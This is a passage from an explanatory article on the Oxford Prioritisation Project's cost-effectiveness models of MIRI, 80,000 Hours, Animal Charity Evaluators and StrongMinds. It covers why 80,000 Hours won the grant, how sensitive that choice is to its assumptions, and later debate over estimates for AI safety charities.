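The value of the future could be negative too. The reader who questioned the figure of 10^17 observed that nobody knows how good or bad the far future will be. If a donor thinks there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the expected value of preventing extinction is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. If the odds are reversed, the expected value is negative, and a larger future population makes it more negative.

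## How MIRI compared with the other three organisations

An estimate for MIRI only needs to be accurate enough to show a donor whether another charity would do more with the same money. The Project compared MIRI with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers; Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for the most effective ways to help animals; and StrongMinds, which treats depression among women in Africa with group talking therapy.

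### Choosing the candidates

Making a principled shortlist proved too difficult, so the two leaders chose organisations based on their hunches about impact and how much they thought the team would learn from modelling each one. Lagerros and Sittler later described the choice as "highly subjective and under-justified", but they were satisfied with it because it gave a smaller team a task it could finish.

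The team replaced the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and was originally on its list, with Animal Charity Evaluators after finding the institute's impact too difficult to understand. One reader of the final decision called this measurability bias, a preference for charities whose effects are easier to measure. The reader sympathised, since it is hard to award a prize on hunches alone, but wanted people to look for ways to avoid the bias.

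The objection has some force, because the Good Food Institute's impact depends on how soon people give up meat, which seems no harder to guess than whether a small team will solve MIRI's research agenda. If the Project could put a probability distribution on MIRI's chances, it could have done the same for the institute. But a team that cared only about what was easy to measure would have dropped MIRI first. With a few weeks left, there was also a case for modelling something the Project could at least describe.

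Because the candidates were chosen partly for what could be learned from them, a donor can't infer that the best of these four organisations is the best available.

### From money to welfare

The 80,000 Hours model counts career changes. The charity tracks people who change their plans because of its advice and scores each change by how much good it expects to result. A score of 1 is worth roughly one Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10% of one's income to effective charities. The Project adopted this equivalence and Giving What We Can's own estimate of a pledge's value, which allows for people who would have given anyway and people who stop giving. One reader calculated that, under the model, a change with a score of 10 was worth more than $500,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which implies more than $50,000 for a single pledge.

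In *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported just over 1,500 plan changes, adjusted for their scores, and spending of about £700,000. That is about £470 per change, not counting some 28 person-years of work. At this rate, £10,000 would buy about 21 changes, worth more than $1 million in donations at the value above, or about 80 times the gift.

This rough check uses the charity's past average, and the next £10,000 might buy much less. The issue of the EA Newsletter that announced the Project's models also reported a $1.125 million grant from Open Philanthropy to 80,000 Hours, which was far larger than the Project's gift.

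A donation to Animal Charity Evaluators helps animals indirectly, by paying for research that leads other donors to better charities. Modelling this effect requires estimates of how much money the research redirects, how much more good that money does, and how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a person's.

The main quantities for StrongMinds are the cost of treating one person, how much and for how long the treatment relieves depression, and how bad depression is. The Project's members asked for help from someone who had already modelled the charity's cost-effectiveness.

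| Organisation | What a donation buys | What the welfare estimate depends on | Result and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Career changes | The value of a Giving What We Can pledge | Chosen for the grant; figures missing |
| MIRI | Part of a research career | The risk of an AI catastrophe, MIRI's influence on it and the size of the future | Not in first place; figures missing |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Research and advice for donors | Money redirected and the weight given to animals | Figures missing |
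| StrongMinds | Group therapy | Time free of depression and how bad depression is | Figures missing |

The former member's remark about two orders of magnitude suggests that the highest of the four estimates was roughly 100 times the lowest. The organisation that came last is also not identified.

### Why 80,000 Hours won

The Project combined the four models' results rather than simply ranking the raw figures. The member who had built the 80,000 Hours model told a reader that this method seemed to favour work with lower risks and lower returns, "probably due to the Bayesian prior". Some of the people 80,000 Hours advises go into global health, where the returns are fairly safe. MIRI's work is all high-risk, so the member expected 80,000 Hours to beat MIRI even with a more realistic model.

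The member admitted that this argument was "handwaving" and that the team should have modelled the point properly. People who donate money based on a calculation should know why it gave the result it did, but the words "seems" and "probably" suggest that at least one team member didn't fully know.

It matters because the ranges in the 80,000 Hours model were probably too narrow. The model gave a plan change the same average value and standard deviation as a pledge. The reader pointed out that plan changes vary far more than pledges. Some people take up risky careers that might do enormous good, but the reader thought some other changes were less valuable than a pledge, even among those with a score of 10. Someone who answered for 80,000 Hours agreed that the standard deviation should be larger.

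With a sceptical prior, a range that is too narrow gives a charity an unfair advantage. In the earlier example with a lognormal prior, MIRI had an adjusted score of about 16. If a calculation gave 80,000 Hours a score of 100 with an error of about a factor of three, its adjusted score would be 40, well above MIRI's. An error of a factor of ten would reduce it to 10, below MIRI's. These scores are invented, but they show that the grant could have gone to a different charity even if nobody had changed their mind about how good either one was on average.

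Readers also questioned the average. A student could score 10 by saying they will "become a major advocate of effective causes", and one reader doubted that such a student does as much good as half a million dollars' worth of mosquito nets. 80,000 Hours replied that a few outliers can raise the mean a great deal, citing the Global Priorities Project, which might have had as much impact as $100 million given to the Against Malaria Foundation.

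One success on that scale would be worth 200 plan changes at $500,000 each, so the average could still be correct even if all the others failed. The reader answered that it would then be better to estimate the outliers directly than to convert everything into pledges. The reader has the stronger argument, because if the value of 80,000 Hours comes mostly from a few extraordinary cases, its estimate has the same long-tail problem as MIRI's, and counting pledges hides it.

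Another worry was that the model gave 80,000 Hours full credit for every career change, including those that would have happened without it. The charity argued that Giving What We Can had already corrected the value of a pledge for this, and that 80,000 Hours didn't count everyone it had influenced to take the pledge.

### Does the winner's estimate depend on MIRI's?

The good done by 80,000 Hours depends quite heavily on whether work like MIRI's is worthwhile. Most of the career changes with a score of 10 involved either existential risk or charities that help other charities do more. The person answering for 80,000 Hours thought such work was at least five times as cost-effective as mosquito nets, so that giving it $100,000 would do at least as much good as spending $500,000 on nets. The Project's estimates for 80,000 Hours and MIRI nevertheless seem to have been separate, since it valued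 career changes through pledges and mosquito nets, neither of which requires a view about AI.

A model that took account of this would carry over errors from the MIRI estimate. Suppose that £10,000 given to 80,000 Hours leads other people to give £50,000 to health charities and £20,000 to research as good as MIRI's. If £10,000 does 1 unit of good in health and 10 units at MIRI, the gift to 80,000 Hours does 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 units. If the MIRI figure is ten times too high, the correct total is 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 units, so the estimate for 80,000 Hours is about 3.6 times too high.

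The ranking stays the same, though. On these assumptions, a gift to 80,000 Hours always does twice as much good as a gift to MIRI, plus 5 units, so MIRI cannot come out ahead even if the estimate of its value is wrong. The ranking changes if 80,000 Hours attracts only £2,000 for such research. The gift to 80,000 Hours then does 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 units of good, compared with 10 for MIRI, and MIRI comes out ahead whenever its figure is above 6.25.

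So a donor who is confident that each pound given to 80,000 Hours brings in more than a pound's worth of good safety research can choose between it and MIRI without a model of MIRI. That seems a stronger argument for the grant than the one about the prior, although it needs evidence about where people go after taking 80,000 Hours' advice.

### Assumptions that would change the order

MIRI's rank depends mainly on how many future people a donor counts and how strong the sceptical prior is. A donor who counts a very large number of future people and adjusts uncertain estimates only a little would probably rank MIRI first. Counting only people alive today would cut the estimate for MIRI enormously but hardly change the one for 80,000 Hours, because pledges and mosquito nets mostly help people who are alive now or soon will be.

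The value placed on an animal's life could matter just as much for the Animal Charity Evaluators estimate. If the Project had valued a year of a hen's life at a hundredth of a year of human life, a donor who thought a ten-thousandth more reasonable would have to divide that estimate by 100, a factor as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four estimates.

Views about how bad mental illness is make less difference to StrongMinds' cost-effectiveness than one might expect. In the discussion where the Project asked for help with StrongMinds, a reader questioned the claim that mental health problems are 10 to 18 times worse than people think. On the usual scale, a year with severe depression has 0.35 of the value of a healthy year, so a cure gains 0.65. "Ten times worse" might mean that the year has only 0.035 of the value. A cure would then gain 0.965, which makes StrongMinds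 only about 1.5 times as cost-effective. It could also mean that each year of depression loses 6.5 healthy years. StrongMinds would then be ten times as cost-effective, but a year of severe depression would be far worse than a year of being dead, which the reader found implausible.

The value of a pledge is the most important empirical assumption in the 80,000 Hours model. The whole model is built on Giving What We Can's estimate of this value, so if the true value is a tenth of the estimate, the charity's result also falls to a tenth. The estimate covers decades of future giving by people who had mostly only just promised to give, so one reader was right to be surprised that the write-up didn't test it, despite having a long section on limitations.

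### What readers made of the models

The leaders were happy with the models, although they were speculative, but few other people seem to have taken an interest. The EA Newsletter went to 41,477 subscribers, yet at most ten people came to hear the final decision. The leaders gave the mention in MIRI's newsletter as an example of the attention the models did get, but it was a single line in Bensinger's list of general updates.

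Some readers of the review thought the Project's work was too detailed for most students and not deep enough for professional researchers. One said that writing a useful comment on a single post could take a whole evening. This reader had skipped most of the early posts but found the models interesting, which supports the leaders' advice that any similar group should start building models on the first day.

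Another reader had hoped for "something more radical" than a grant to 80,000 Hours, and suggested that a future project should rule out charities that effective altruists already favour. This would encourage original research, but it is an odd rule for people trying to do the most good, since popularity doesn't make a charity less effective.

The critic objected that the two leaders could have earned £6,000 in the same time. Had they donated it, a charity would have received £16,000 instead of £10,000, so the research was worthwhile only if 80,000 Hours was at least 1.6 times as cost-effective as that charity. The critic thought the leaders could easily have earned £12.50 an hour, which raises the required ratio to 2.

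Either figure looks easy to reach given the hundredfold range that the former member cited in reply, but the Centre for Effective Altruism wouldn't have picked a charity at random. The Project's leaders guessed that the Centre would have used the money about as well. They also thought a grant of £1,000 to £2,000 might have brought nearly all the same benefits, and with so little money, the direct value of choosing well could hardly have justified the time. The case for the Project therefore has to rest mostly on what its members learned and whether anyone used the models afterwards.

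### Later uses

A few people used the Oxford Prioritisation Project's figures. When someone asked how to convert the results of the Global Priorities Project's calculator from researchers to donations, another person suggested dividing by the cost of a researcher, with the Oxford project's $1.8 million as one possible figure. At that cost, if one more researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, a dollar lowers it by about 6 in ten trillion. The person who answered called such inputs "fake numbers but still acceptable" for comparing orders of magnitude.

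Another commenter found that the Project's result for AI was about ten times lower than another author's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk. Even at the lower figure, and counting only the present generation, work on AI was more cost-effective than the usual ways of fighting global poverty. The commenter thought that preparing alternative foods for agricultural catastrophes was better still, but no organisation doing that was on the Project's shortlist.

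The higher estimate assumed that a year of research costs $50,000. A critic thought the true figure might be about ten times that, because salaries are often higher, organisations have overheads, and people with rare skills are hard to hire even with more money. In a survey by 80,000 Hours, effective altruist organisations were willing on average to give up about $4 million in donations to bring forward a senior hire by three years. At that rate, the Project's £10,000 would be worth three and a half days of a senior employee's time.

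The author agreed that $50,000 was too low, but had kept it partly to account for a researcher doing more good now than when thousands of others are working. Even at $500,000, the estimate came to about $10 per year of healthy life. If the Project's $1.8 million covers a 36-year career, it also comes to $50,000 a year. In that case, the Project's figure for AI was also too high, even though it was the lower of the two.

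Estimates like these are still scarce. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities, such as an estimate of how much a $10 million donation to one of them would reduce the risk of extinction by 2035. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, replied that the field changes so quickly that estimates soon lose their value. MIRI, for example, has moved from research to policy. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the only promising approach was to state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. That would have suited the Project, because its ranking depends heavily on how a donor values animals and future people.

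Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, was considering rudimentary analyses of its own. Its representative in the discussion suggested that people in a small field are reluctant to criticise each other's work in public, and that large funders gain little by publishing their reasoning. By April 2026 Manifund had published one analysis, of YouTubers who make videos about AI safety, and planned no others.

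Michael Dickens, who builds models of this kind, told Trazzi that there was no GiveWell for AI safety and that nobody had made even rough estimates. After a reminder about some models that Nuño Sempere had built in 2021, Dickens corrected himself and called them the only such effort he knew of. Nobody in the discussion mentioned the Project's model of MIRI, which was by then eight years old. Dickens expected such models to need made-up inputs that readers would dispute and that could radically change the answer, but he still thought people should build more of them.
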